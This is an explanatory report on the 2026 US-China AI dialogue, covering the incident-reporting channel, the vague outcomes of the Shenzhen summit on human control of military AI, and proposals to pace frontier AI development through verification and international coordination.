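The US and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026; CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It was unclear what would count as an incident or who would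 receive the reports.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had recommended something similar in July. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

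The Shenzhen talks produced two results, both vague. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump then told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he had not explained what they would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would work. Trump had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue would take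 place on the 27th.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, dates the request to 28 July and says that leading figures from all the major developers supported it. The employees asked for tools to control the speed of development, not for a particular limit. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

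No government appears to have proposed a shared technology-based limit on frontier AI. The United States restricts the chips that China can buy or rent, and tightened those rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, but it does not offer to restrict its own chips. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That would limit location, but he announced it while promoting construction at home, not as a way to restrain AI. That month, one House Democrat called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The detailed plans for a worldwide limit, such as the MIRI draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), still come from outside government.
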